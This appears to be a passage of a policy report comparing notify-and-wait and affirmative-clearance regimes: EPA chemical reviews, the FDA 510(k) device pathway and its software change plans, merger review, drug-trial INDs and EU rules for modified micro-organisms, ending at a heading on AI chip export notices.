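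A Senate committee followed with its own draft in February. The draft would sort chemicals into tiers and speed up treatment for some, but it sets no new timelines for them, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, supported some of the streamlining but warned that the draft would let certain chemicals reach the market without any EPA review. By 26 March nobody had formally introduced either draft, according to Wiley Rein's *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026).

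The EPA's authority to charge fees was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Congress extended it only to 11 December and postponed the amendments, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). In November, after the midterm elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, National Law Review's *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026) described a further renewal before the end of the year as possible, but substantive changes to the law as unlikely.

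### Why the reviews run late

The new default cannot be the whole explanation, because it applied both in fiscal 2017, when the EPA completed 485 reviews, and in 2023, when it completed 145. The exemption backlog also began under the opposite default. But the 2016 Act did remove the limit on how late a neglected case could become, since the case now stays in the queue until someone deals with it.

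Engler's explanation, that the EPA finds possible risk almost everywhere, fits the years after 2020, when the backlog grew as "not likely" findings became less common. It fits fiscal 2017 less well. The EPA restricted or blocked 57% of the chemicals whose reviews it completed that year, yet it finished more reviews than in any later year. This suggests the agency can reach strict findings quickly, although it may have begun with its easier cases. Lenient findings also did little to shrink the backlog in 2019 and 2020, when the EPA completed about as many reviews as in the previous two years but firms filed less than half as many notices.

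Good evidence points to a staff shortage at the EPA, though nobody has measured how much of the delay it caused. GAO found that the agency had struggled to recruit and train the people it needed. *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process*, in Chemical Processing, reports that the EPA's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2023 and also found that the new chemicals division lacked standard procedures for key tasks. The inspector general had opened the audit after staff complained that managers were putting the 90-day deadline ahead of safety. The deadline may therefore have put pressure on reviewers even though the EPA nearly always missed it.

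The staffing problem has probably grown since then. Freedhoff told the Senate in March 2026 that about a quarter of EPA staff had left within a year. That figure covers the whole agency, so the loss among chemical reviewers could be larger or smaller. The shift towards exemptions in 2025 is more direct evidence, because the EPA sped up the exemption queue with its existing staff while its work on the other queue slowed.

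GAO's later audit put more weight on management. According to E&E News' *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays*, the auditors faulted the lack of a standardised review process, whereas the EPA had pointed to staff and resources. The auditors interviewed 19 representatives of manufacturers, who were likely to favour GAO's explanation. In *EPA's New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed*, GAO also criticised the EPA's improvement plan because the agency had written it without consulting manufacturers or working out what resources it would need.

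Firms cause some of the delay. In the December 2024 rule, EPA blamed late information from applicants for "rework", in which reviewers redo all or part of a risk assessment. In the first nine months of fiscal 2025, 94 of the 404 assessments EPA completed were rework. On 1 July 2025, a third of pending notices were waiting for the firm to act, and 86 of those needed only its signature on an order.

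But a late submission is not always the applicant's fault. One manufacturer told GAO that it did not know what to send because the EPA's guidance dated from June 1997, Manufacturing Dive reported. Engler denies that missing data cause the delays at all, while Freedhoff warned that the Senate draft could stop the EPA from getting data it needs to finish a review. The published totals cannot settle this because they do not separate delays caused by a firm that left out a study from those caused by a reviewer who raised a new question in month eight. Telling them apart would require a record for each case of who paused the review, for how long and why.

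## The FDA's 510(k) pathway for medical devices

The FDA moved from passive to affirmative clearance for medical devices in 1990, 26 years before the EPA did the same for chemicals. It also handles far more filings. It cleared 2,895 devices in fiscal 2013, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro, 2014), whereas the EPA has never completed more than 485 chemical reviews in a year since its own change. One reason is that FDA reviewers compare a new device with one already on the market and usually do not judge whether either is safe in itself.

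### Three classes and a 90-day notice

Before 1976 a firm could sell most devices without prior review. The FDA sometimes required review by classifying a device as a drug, as it did with contact lenses and pregnancy tests. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, went on sale in late 1970. By 1975 reports had linked it to at least 16 deaths, according to the history of the law in the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976.

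Congress had tried notify-and-wait in medicine before. Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA had 60 days to look for safety problems in a new drug, and if it found none the maker could start selling. In 1962 Congress replaced that rule with a requirement for approval. The device makers who negotiated the 1976 law thought the drug approval process was slow and expensive, and were determined to stay out of it. O'Reilly (2019), the junior member of their team, recalls this in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*

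The Amendments sorted devices into three classes by risk. The examples come from GAO's *Medical Devices* (1988).

| Class | Examples | Controls that Congress planned |
|---|---|---|
| I | Bedpans, tongue depressors | General rules for all devices, such as good manufacturing practice |
| II | Syringes, hearing aids | The general rules, plus a performance standard for each type of device |
| III | Heart valves, pacemakers | The general rules, plus premarket approval, in which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness |

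The Amendments also added section 510(k), which created the 90-day notice. Any new type of device went into Class III automatically, but a device that was substantially equivalent to one sold before the Amendments could enter the market on the same terms as the older product. Congress made this exception out of fairness, because existing devices could stay on sale while the FDA reviewed them, and their makers would otherwise have had a temporary monopoly.

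O'Reilly describes substantial equivalence as a temporary bridge. His side expected the FDA to readily move devices into lower classes, and expected most new products to reach the market that way.

The 510(k) pathway became the main route to market because the alternatives took too much work. GAO reported that the FDA needed about 1,200 hours to review one application for premarket approval and 40 staff-years to write one performance standard. By August 1988 the FDA had not completed any standards for Class II devices, and it had called for approval applications for only 9 of about 150 older types of Class III device. Roughly 36,000 devices and modifications had reached the market after FDA review since 1976, 94% of them through 510(k). Some pacemakers and heart valves were therefore entering the market through the same kind of comparison as low-risk devices such as bedpans.

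### What silence meant before 1990

Under the 1976 Act, a firm had to notify the FDA but did not need a reply. The Institute of Medicine says a Class I device could enter the market if the FDA agreed with the notice or failed to respond within 90 days. Dickinson (1996), a journalist who covered the industry, describes the same default more broadly, as an "automatic marketing after 90 days" that manufacturers had become comfortable with. In one case, a device went on sale on day 91 and the FDA sent its objection on day 96.

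The FDA seems to have rarely missed the deadline. Dickinson mentions only "a couple of close calls". GAO examined more than 1,000 notices and found that almost every file contained a form with the reviewer's recommendation and two managers' signatures. But many files did not explain the decision, so GAO could not tell whether reviewers were following the FDA's policy.

Congress changed the default outcome in the *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* through its definition of substantial equivalence. A device now counts as substantially equivalent only if the FDA "by order has found" that it passes the test. Without that finding, a new device stays in Class III, and the firm cannot sell it without premarket approval or a change of class. The Act kept the 90-day notice and the name "premarket notification", but the procedure now required affirmative clearance from the FDA.

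Manufacturers disliked the change. Dickinson reports that backlogs built up as the FDA tried to issue the orders, and that many in the industry suspected the agency of making 510(k) more like premarket approval. Shapiro, a Washington lawyer who defends the pathway, says administrative reforms in 1996 helped reduce the backlog. In 1997 Congress exempted most Class I devices and some Class II devices from the notice requirement so that reviewers could concentrate on riskier products. The EPA, by contrast, has narrowed its exemptions since it moved to affirmative clearance.

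The 1990 Act also gave the FDA more power over devices already on sale. Hospitals had 10 working days to report any death that a device had probably caused or contributed to. The FDA could order a recall if it found a reasonable probability of serious harm, although Shapiro notes that it has issued only a handful of such orders.

### How reviewers decide whether two devices are equivalent

Congress did not define substantial equivalence in 1976. According to Dickinson, Peter Barton Hutt, the FDA's chief counsel in the last stages of drafting, later admitted that he had "no idea" what the term meant. The agency took ten years to publish a working definition, which Congress adopted with little change in 1990.

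FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program*, the guidance of 1986, sets out the reasoning. A reviewer asks these questions in order:

1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, it fails.
2. Does it use the same technology, meaning materials, design, energy source and so on? If so, it passes.
3. If the technology differs, could the difference affect safety or effectiveness? If not, it passes.
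4. If it could, does the new technology raise new types of question about safety or effectiveness? If so, it fails.
5. Do scientists have an accepted way of measuring the effect of the change? If not, it fails.
6. Do the data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the old one? If so, it passes.

The first question, whether a new device has the same use as an existing one, requires judgment. The FDA accepted that a catheter for a vein near the collarbone had the same use as one for a vein in the thigh, because both gave access to the patient's blood. It refused a catheter for delivering drugs to the spinal canal, though the design was similar to that of an existing catheter for blood vessels, because the new device posed a risk of spinal cord injury that the existing one did not.

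The FDA often cleared devices whose technology had changed. For example, some makers of electrocardiographs, which record the heart's electrical activity, replaced the analogue display with a digital one. This could have made the readings less accurate, but reviewers had always had to check the display's accuracy, and makers could measure it with standard bench tests.

New heart valves usually failed at the fifth step, even when the design had changed only slightly. A redesigned valve might be less likely to become blocked but more likely to fracture. The FDA had no accepted test for weighing one risk against the other, so it could not call the two valves equivalent. The same difficulty could arise in comparing a new AI model with an earlier one.

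The fourth question gives reviewers the most discretion. The statutory test is whether new technology raises "different questions" of safety, but the FDA considers whether it raises new *types* of question. Philip Phillips, a former deputy director at the FDA's device centre, explained in the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010) that the extra word was needed because any change in technology can raise a new question, so a literal reading would have taken away much of the agency's discretion. When manufacturers began adding wireless connections to existing devices, the FDA set requirements for testing and labelling instead of doing a full new assessment of every product.

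### What evidence a notice contains

Phillips also disputed the common belief that firms can get a device cleared without data. Every notice contains at least a description and a side-by-side comparison with an existing device. If these do not show how the device will perform, the firm adds results from laboratory, animal or patient tests.

The FDA asks for more evidence when a device's description is less precise. It would accept a statement that a surgical instrument is made of surgical-grade stainless steel, like others on sale. It would normally ask for tests of a new polyurethane pacemaker lead, because polyurethane leads can differ in chemistry and manufacture.

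A 1997 Act of Congress requires the FDA to accept the "least burdensome" evidence that would show equivalence where a device's technology has changed. The Act also generally stops the FDA from refusing a device because doctors might use it for something not on the label, though the FDA can require the label to warn about a foreseeable use of this kind. The EPA's review of a chemical, by contrast, has to cover foreseeable uses.

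Clearance means less than patients may suppose. For premarket approval, an FDA reviewer assesses whether a device is reasonably safe and effective, while under 510(k) the reviewer assesses only whether it is equivalent to another device, which may never have been assessed itself. FDA panels sorted pre-1976 devices into classes by type but did not evaluate individual products. The agency has long held that clearance is not a finding of safety, and the Supreme Court accepted this in 1996. Manufacturers may not advertise a cleared device as "approved by FDA".

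### How small differences add up along a chain

The FDA's 1986 guidance describes a short series of real devices for breaking up stones in the urinary tract. The first, on sale before 1976, shattered stones with an electrical discharge from an electrode that a doctor passed into the bladder. The FDA then cleared a device that worked the same way in the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder. The next device broke up kidney stones from outside the body by sending shock waves through water and then through the patient. The FDA decided that this one was not equivalent, because the waves might affect the heart, the lungs or other organs.

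The comparison worked here because the third machine was such a large jump. Small changes are harder to catch. Suppose tests cannot detect a performance loss of 3% or less, and each of ten successive devices is 3% worse than the one before. All ten pass, but the last performs about 26% worse than the original. Improvements can accumulate in the same way, but a reviewer who looks only at the latest change cannot tell whether the devices are getting better or worse.

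Before 1990 the FDA was supposed to tie each new device to one sold before the Act. In practice it let firms compare a device with a recently cleared one and treated the similarity as evidence of a link to a pre-Act device. GAO objected that the old rule let a firm match the performance of a 1976 product even when better ones had since come on the market. It recommended comparison with devices currently on sale.

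Congress followed only part of this advice. Since 1990 a firm has been able to cite a newer device as its predicate without tracing the chain of earlier predicates behind it, but the firm does not have to choose a high-quality device. The Institute of Medicine points out that a product inferior to the current state of the art can still qualify if the firm finds a weak enough predicate that is still eligible.

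Weak predicates are also hard to remove. The law bars a device from use as a predicate only if the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. If a manufacturer withdraws a device voluntarily, a competitor can in principle still cite it. The FDA estimated that 29% of cleared devices had never gone on sale or were no longer available. It did not know how many of these had failed for safety reasons and how many had sold badly.

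The Institute also found that the FDA's databases were too poor to trace the chain behind a current device. The agency therefore relies on past decisions that it cannot easily inspect. Each decision binds the agency unless it rescinds the decision or bars the device from the market.

Some firms cite several predicates. In a "split predicate", the firm cites one device for its intended use and another for its technology, so neither predicate has both. An internal FDA analysis found that devices whose notices cited more than five predicates had a higher average rate of adverse-event reports. This is weak evidence that citing many predicates causes harm, because complicated devices probably need more predicates and may also go wrong more often.

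Once a device is cleared, the firm must file a new notice before making any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but it largely decides for itself whether a change meets that standard. After a series of modifications that each seemed too minor to report, the device on sale may differ considerably from the one the FDA reviewed.

### The 90-day clock and the fees behind it

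The 90-day period is now a performance target for the FDA. Congress introduced user fees for device reviews in 2002 and renewed them in 2007, and in return the agency agreed to goals such as completing at least 90% of 510(k) reviews within 90 days. Firms pay a fee with each notice. As the Institute of Medicine described the arrangement in 2011, the fees depended on the FDA meeting its goals and on Congress keeping its own funding above a set level.

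This gave the FDA a much stronger reason to finish reviews on time than the EPA, which risks refunding a single fee. The Institute warned that if the FDA missed its targets, or could not match the fees with public money, the result could be "a catastrophic disruption of all review activities". It also found that the FDA had moved resources away from work that the fees did not cover. The fees could pay for reviews but not for monitoring the safety of devices already in use, which would show whether the reviews had worked.

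The FDA's 90-day review can take much longer than 90 calendar days. The agency first checks whether a filing is complete, normally within 15 days, and begins the review only after accepting it. If a reviewer later asks for more information, the clock stops, and the firm has up to 180 days to answer. For example, if the FDA reviews a filing for 60 days, waits 120 days for new test results and clears the device 25 days later, it counts 85 days of review, although 205 days have passed.

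A firm may also have trouble challenging a delay. In 2012, Congress required the FDA to document its reasons for significant decisions and to meet deadlines for appeals against them, which had previously sat for months. But an "unable to complete review" letter does not count as a significant decision, according to Shapiro, even though it stops the notice from going any further.

### How often the FDA says no

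Most medical devices are exempt from FDA review. Manufacturers listed 50,189 devices with the agency in the five years to September 2007. The Institute of Medicine reports GAO's estimate that 67% of these were exempt, 31% had entered the market through 510(k) and 1% had entered through premarket approval. Most of the rest used special routes, such as the exemption for devices that treat rare conditions. About 98% of the devices that need review go through 510(k).

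The FDA rarely refuses a notice outright. From 1976 to 2009, it found 1% to 4% of each year's notices not substantially equivalent. It cleared about 90% of the notices for Class I and II devices, so some notices must have ended without a decision, for example because the firm withdrew them.

New technology made little difference to whether the FDA cleared a device. About 15% of the Class II and III devices the FDA ruled on in fiscal 2005 to 2007 had new technological characteristics, and it found about 99.5% of these substantially equivalent. Firms probably sent their most novel products for premarket approval instead, which would raise the success rate of the rest. Even so, a test that almost everyone passes works mainly by discouraging firms from filing weak notices or by getting them to supply more data, and the clearance figures don't measure either effect.

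### The 2011 verdict and the recall studies

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine to review the pathway. In 2011 the institute's committee concluded that a test of substantial equivalence cannot ensure that devices are safe and effective, and that Congress should replace it. The committee based this mainly on the design of the test, rather than on a count of injuries. Reviewers measure similarity to a predicate, the oldest predicates never had an individual review, and a device cleared by mistake can serve as a predicate for the next one. However, the committee accepted that decades of clinical use give some confidence in the older Class II devices still on the market.

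Shapiro replies that the pathway suits the broad range of moderate-risk devices, and that the 1976 plan it displaced was unworkable. Reviewers can demand clinical data when they need it, and each review adds to what the FDA knows about that type of device. He is right about the old plan, because the FDA could not have written standards for hundreds of device types at 40 staff-years each. This explains why the FDA relied on comparisons, but it does not answer the committee's point that a device can be equivalent to its predicate and still be unsafe.

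Critics often cite recalls as evidence of actual harm. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), by Diana Zuckerman and colleagues, examined how the devices in 113 recalls had reached the market. These were the recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA judged most likely to involve serious injury or death. Eighty of the devices (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) had come through premarket approval, and 8 had been exempt from review.

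The 71% figure has to be compared with the number of devices each route let through. If 510(k) supplied 98% of reviewed devices and every device were equally likely to be recalled, it would also account for about 98% of recalls among those devices. Its actual share was 80 out of 101, or 79%. A rough calculation from GAO's count of listed devices gives about 5 serious recalls per 1,000 devices for 510(k) and about 40 per 1,000 for premarket approval. The recall figures and GAO's count cover different years, so only the size of the gap between the two rates is very informative.

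That gap does not show that 510(k) is the better review, because premarket approval is for devices that keep people alive or could badly hurt them. A fault in a heart valve is more likely to lead to a serious recall than a fault in a hearing aid. A fair comparison would need devices of similar risk that had gone through each review, and would need to separate faults that a fuller review could have caught, such as a bad design, from those it could not, such as a contaminated batch.

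Recalls are also an incomplete record of harm, because someone has to notice a fault and report it. Dickinson wrote in 1996 that inspectors found deficiencies in complaint files and reporting at about 80% of the device companies they visited for routine or complaint-driven inspections. The Institute of Medicine's history of the law makes the same point about monitoring in general. If few people are looking for injuries, a low count is weak evidence of the quality of the review.

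### Clearing software changes in advance

The rule on modifications is awkward for software, especially for devices that use AI. A firm that sells a program for finding tumours in scans may want to retrain it every few months. Each retraining could significantly affect the program's accuracy, and so might require another notice and wait.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA express authority to clear a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan the firm describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what effect it expects. If the FDA clears the plan, the firm can later make those changes without a new 510(k) notification. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rule. The maker of the tumour program might, for example, get permission in advance to retrain it on scans from new hospitals, as long as the program still met a stated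 level of accuracy. The maker would need to submit a new notification to extend the program to a different disease.

Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA decides whether to allow a software change before the changed software exists. Reviewers judge the firm's proposed tests and limits, then rely on the firm to apply them. This suits changes whose effects the firm can measure against a fixed standard, but it works badly when nobody knows in advance what the next version will be able to do. Many devices could use such plans, since the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by January 2025.

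Congress also required a competitor that wants to use such a device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not a later version that the manufacturer changed under the plan. The new product is therefore compared with software that FDA reviewers have examined.

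## Mergers, drug trials and modified organisms, where silence still permits

Congress ended passive clearance for chemicals and medical devices but kept it for large mergers, and the FDA still uses it for drug trials. A new pacemaker lead therefore needs an FDA decision before it goes on sale, but a company may give a new drug to its first volunteers if the FDA raises no objection within 30 days. In the European Union, whether silence permits laboratory work with genetically modified micro-organisms depends on how dangerous the work is.

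### Thirty days to examine a merger

US companies used to complete a merger first and argue with the government about it afterwards. By then customers could already be paying more, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, and courts often would not break up the merged company even when the government proved the deal was illegal. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 gave the government a chance to review mergers before companies completed them.

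The Act covers deals above a certain value, which rose to $126.4 million in February 2025, though for some deals coverage also depends on the size of the companies. Buyer and seller usually both file with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which decide between them who will investigate. The companies then wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a sale out of bankruptcy. If neither agency acts in that time, the companies may complete the deal.

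An agency that needs more time sends a second request, which is a demand for further documents and data. Suppose two companies file on 1 March and the FTC sends a second request on 28 March. If the companies finish answering on 31 July, the FTC has 30 more days, until 30 August, and the original 30-day wait has become six months. The length of the wait depends on how much the FTC asks for and how fast the companies answer.

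After 30 August the FTC cannot make the companies wait longer on its own authority. It has to ask a federal court for an injunction, which the court may refuse. In August 2025 the FTC challenged Edwards Lifesciences' plan to buy JenaValve, a rival developer of heart valves. A court blocked the deal, and the companies abandoned it. Another court ruled against the FTC's challenge to the purchase of Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but the FTC says its lawsuit led the buyer to sell part of a competing business.

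In fiscal 2025 the agencies could have sent a second request in 1,944 transactions. They opened an initial investigation into 189 (9.7%) and sent second requests in only 41 (2.1%). The agencies counted 18 enforcement actions that year, including two against deals that nobody had reported under the Act. Of the 18, five were lawsuits, five were settlements, four ended with the companies abandoning the deal, and four ended with them restructuring it.

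Larger deals were much more likely to draw a second request. Four of the 19 worth more than $10 billion drew one, compared with none of the 195 worth between $200 million and $300 million.

### When filings doubled

The FTC's figures also show what happened when the agencies suddenly had far more deals to review. In an early termination, an agency lets the companies complete a deal before the 30 days are over.

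| Fiscal year | Transactions reported | Second requests | Second requests as a share of eligible transactions | Early terminations granted, out of those requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,089 | 61 | 3.0% | 1,107 of 1,507 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 48 | 3.0% | 861 of 1,133 |
| 2021 | 3,520 | 66 | 1.9% | 417 of 2,124 |
| 2022 | 3,152 | 47 | 1.6% | 5 of 1,345 |
| 2023 | 1,805 | 37 | 2.1% | 0 of 780 |
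| 2024 | 2,031 | 59 | 3.0% | 3 of 858 |
| 2025 | 2,006 | 41 | 2.1% | 265 of 911 |

Merger filings more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, but second requests rose by only 38%. In 2022 the agencies sent one fewer second request than in 2020, although they had nearly twice as many deals to consider. The likelier explanation is that they had enough staff for roughly 50 big investigations a year and let the rest through, though the extra deals may have been unusually harmless. If deals had needed affirmative clearance, the same surge would have produced a backlog like the EPA's.

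In August 2021 the FTC tried to get around the deadline by sending form letters to companies whose deals it had not finished investigating. The letters warned that the investigation remained open and that the companies would complete the deal at their own risk. They did not extend the waiting period, but under the Act the end of that period does not make a merger lawful, and the government can still sue after the companies have combined. A fixed review period is less useful to a company if it ends with such a letter.

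Outsiders have little chance of judging how well the agencies choose their cases. Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026) found that formal agency statements covered only a fraction of the known second-request investigations that closed in 2025.

### The fight over the merger form

The agencies want more information on the first day of a review because they believe the original form, which is nearly 50 years old, gives them too little about modern deals. In February 2025 they introduced a longer form that required more detail about the companies' ownership and the markets where they compete, so that staff could spot problems within the first 30 days.

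The US Chamber of Commerce and other plaintiffs sued, and on 12 February 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down the new form. Steptoe's *Back to Pre-2025 Hart-Scott-Rodino Rules and Form Following Fifth Circuit Order* reports that the court found the FTC had exceeded its authority and that the changes were unnecessary and arbitrary. On 19 March an appeals court refused to keep the form in use during the FTC's appeal. Companies went back to the old form, although the agencies still accept the new one from anyone who chooses to use it.

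The agencies asked for public comments in March 2026 and are considering a new rule whatever happens to the appeal. Skadden's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* (2026) was still advising companies in August to watch for one. The FTC can ask for the missing information during the first 30 days, as Hunton's *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form* points out, but companies do not have to answer unless it sends a second request. A regulator that can extend its review can manage with a notice that contains little information. Before 2016, the EPA had much more trouble with such notices because it could not restrict a chemical for missing data alone.

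### What it costs to merge early

Companies that complete a deal without filing, or before the waiting period ends, face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 a day. The same penalty applies to "gun jumping", in which the buyer starts running the target's business too soon. In one case, two oil companies under common management took over much of a third company's daily operations before completing their $1.4 billion purchase of it. The three agreed to pay $5.6 million.

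That is 0.4% of the purchase price, so the fine alone might not deter a buyer in a hurry. The agencies also generally seek no penalty the first time a company forgets to file, if it corrects the mistake promptly and explains it. They received 31 late corrective filings in fiscal 2025 and brought three penalty cases. In the largest, which is still pending, the investment firm KKR is accused of altering and withholding documents, among other violations, and faces a maximum penalty of more than $650 million.

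Passive clearance has probably survived in merger review because the agencies have no concerns about most deals. A duty to approve each one would require about 2,000 decisions a year and change few outcomes. Passive clearance also fits the burden of proof, since a merger is legal unless the government can persuade a court otherwise.

### The first human trial of a new drug

A company or university that wants to test a new drug on people files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA. Despite the name, it works as a notice. Under the federal trial regulations in the eCFR, an IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can also let the trial start sooner.

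A clinical hold is an order to delay a trial or suspend one already under way. For a Phase 1 trial, the earliest kind of human study, the main grounds are:

- The trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators are not qualified to run it.
- The brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
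- The IND does not contain enough information to assess the risks.

The FDA can also object to some trials in life-threatening diseases that exclude men or women because the drug might harm their fertility or their future children. In Phase 2 and 3 trials, which are later and usually larger, it can also object if the design is clearly too poor to meet the study's objectives.

The FDA can impose a hold by telephone and explain it in writing up to 30 days later. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, it first tries to settle the problem with the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. Sponsors wanted more protection when the FDA wrote the current rules in 1987. One asked for 48 hours' warning of a safety hold, and another wanted most other holds to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused both requests in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and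 Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, because a reviewer with 30 days to decide needs a quick way to stop a trial. The EPA had no such tool under the 1976 chemicals law.

Once the FDA imposes a hold, the sponsor can no longer proceed just because the agency is silent. The agency has 30 days to reply to the sponsor's complete response, but the trial stays on hold until the agency gives permission, even if the reply is late. The regime therefore uses passive clearance for most trials and affirmative clearance for those that worry a reviewer.

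In fiscal 2013 the FDA's main drug centre received 1,410 initial INDs and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. Problems with how the sponsor made or tested the drug's ingredients were the most common reason for a hold, ahead of concerns about the trial itself and about animal toxicology. More than half of the held applications became active within a year, so a hold usually meant a delay and a request for better information.

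Those figures are old, and the rate varies by product. Among drugs made from plants, the FDA's initial review ended in a hold or a withdrawal for about a quarter of INDs submitted through 2020, according to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*. That share includes withdrawals, which may explain part of the difference from the older figures.

### Enough evidence for the next step

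Thirty days is short for a medical review, but it is enough partly because the FDA only has to decide whether this particular trial is reasonably safe to begin, not whether the drug works. The sponsor must provide animal and laboratory data to show that the trial is safe, but how much depends on the trial's length and nature. If patients will take the drug for only a few days, the sponsor needs little data on how long it remains stable. Final manufacturing specifications can wait until the end of the research.

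The sponsor also does not have to describe the whole research programme in detail. The FDA confirmed in 1987 that an IND need only describe the study due to start when the 30 days ended. It narrowed the review of Phase 1 trials to the safety of participants because it wanted to remove obstacles to early-stage innovation. The agency admitted that some badly designed studies would go ahead as a result, but thought this would probably be rare and that its safety review would still protect the volunteers.

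For each later trial under the same IND, the sponsor must send the FDA the new plan but need not wait another 30 days before starting. So a sponsor could wait 30 days for a small first study and then begin a much larger one soon after filing the plan. The FDA can impose a hold at any time, but its reviewers may still be reading a later trial's plan while patients are already taking the drug.

A new trial plan also needs approval from an institutional review board, usually based at a hospital or university, which reviews its ethics and risks. So even when the FDA clears a trial by not objecting, someone outside the company must approve it before it can begin. The possibility that nobody will read a notice is therefore less of a concern here than in merger review.

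The United States is now under pressure to start trials faster. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) describes early research moving to China and Australia, and a pilot programme the FDA proposed in June 2026 to bring some of it back. The pilot would leave the 30-day review largely unchanged, and FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus* explains that it focuses on the work sponsors do before filing. Sponsors often run studies earlier than necessary because they are unsure what the FDA expects.

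Under the plan, a sponsor would submit the laboratory and animal data first, then the manufacturing data, then the trial plan. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported in August that the 30-day review period would start only when the last part arrived. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) forecast the first submissions for 2027. A statutory review period can look short because most of the exchange with the regulator happens before it begins.

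### Modified micro-organisms, sorted by danger

The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, including viruses and cells in culture. Contained use means work behind barriers that limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment, such as growing a modified bacterium in a sealed tank. Separate EU rules cover deliberate release. The directive was still in force in August 2026.

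The laboratory assesses the risk itself and puts the work into one of four classes, each with its own level of containment. At level 2 the laboratory restricts access and puts a biohazard sign on the door, while at level 4 workers enter through an airlock, change all their clothes and shower on the way out. The class also determines how long the laboratory must wait.

| Class of work | New to the premises | Once the premises have a record at that level |
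|---|---|---|
| 1, no or negligible risk | Notify the authority of the premises before starting; the directive sets no waiting period | Start without another notice, and keep a record of the risk assessment |
| 2, low risk | Start after 45 days if the authority has not objected, or sooner if it agrees | Start as soon as the notice is in |
| 3 and 4, moderate and high risk | Wait for written consent, due within 90 days | Wait for written consent, due within 45 days |

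A laboratory that has only done class 2 work can begin another class 2 project on the day it files. For its first class 3 project, the authority has 90 days to decide, and the laboratory must keep waiting if the decision is late. The authority has 45 days to review the next class 3 project, but 90 days again if the laboratory moves up to class 4.

One EU law combines registration, notify-and-wait and licensing, and gives faster treatment to premises that the authority already knows. A laboratory doing class 2 work can ask for a formal decision within 45 days instead of relying on silence. This may appeal to a laboratory that needs to reassure an investor or insurer.

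A laboratory can save time by choosing too low a class. The directive partly addresses this weakness by requiring stricter protection whenever the class is in doubt, unless the authority agrees that the evidence supports less. The authority must also check the classification, but a repeat class 2 project may already have begun by the time it does.

An authority can ask for more information or tell the laboratory to change its plans. The days it spends waiting for an answer do not count towards the 45- or 90-day period, and it can forbid the work until it approves. It can also suspend a project later if new information changes the risk. The directive sets no overall limit on these pauses, so passive clearance for class 2 work depends on the authority having no serious questions.

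It is harder to tell how often authorities use these powers. The European Commission summarises national experience every few years, but the latest summary listed in biosafety.be's *EU Regulatory Framework* only runs to December 2018.

### Why silence still works in these cases

These regimes handle many filings without giving each the same attention. Merger staff investigate about a tenth of deals, FDA reviewers assess only the next trial, and EU authorities can concentrate on the higher-risk classes. Volume alone does not distinguish these regimes from the old chemical programme, since the EPA received slightly fewer notices in fiscal 1983 than the FDA's drug centre received INDs in 2013.

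A better explanation is that each regulator can easily extend the wait when information is missing, without first proving that the activity is dangerous. The FTC sends a second request, the FDA imposes a hold, and an EU authority stops the clock by asking a question. The EPA had no equally easy option before 2016.

Penalties for starting early vary more. US merger law imposes daily fines, though they may be small compared with the value of the deal. The FDA can stop every trial under an IND if the sponsor breaks the rules, and sponsors have a strong reason to comply because they will need the agency's approval years later to sell the drug. The EU directive requires inspections but sets no penalties, so deterrence depends on national law.

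The consequences of a regulator's mistake also matter. An early drug trial usually involves few people, and the FDA can stop it before more take the drug, but it cannot undo an injury. Physical barriers limit the damage from a mistake with a low-risk micro-organism. But an escaped organism can reproduce and spread across borders, and the EU does not treat silence as consent for the work where an escape would matter most. Mergers are the hardest of the three to reverse. The government can sue after a deal closes, but Congress introduced the waiting period because courts were reluctant to separate companies that had already combined.

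Three surviving regimes are too few to show which of these features explain their survival. The history of medical devices also casts doubt on a simple explanation. In the 1980s the FDA rarely missed its 90-day deadline and could ask device makers for more data, yet Congress still ended passive clearance for devices.

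## Export notices for powerful computers and AI chips

Two US export rules resemble proposals for frontier AI more closely than merger or drug rules do, because they also base the notice requirement on computing power. The first, which Congress passed in 1997, gave the government ten days to object before an exporter sent a fast computer to countries such as China or Russia. The second, from October 2023, gives the government 25 days to consider exports of certain AI chips.

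### Why Congress added a ten-day wait

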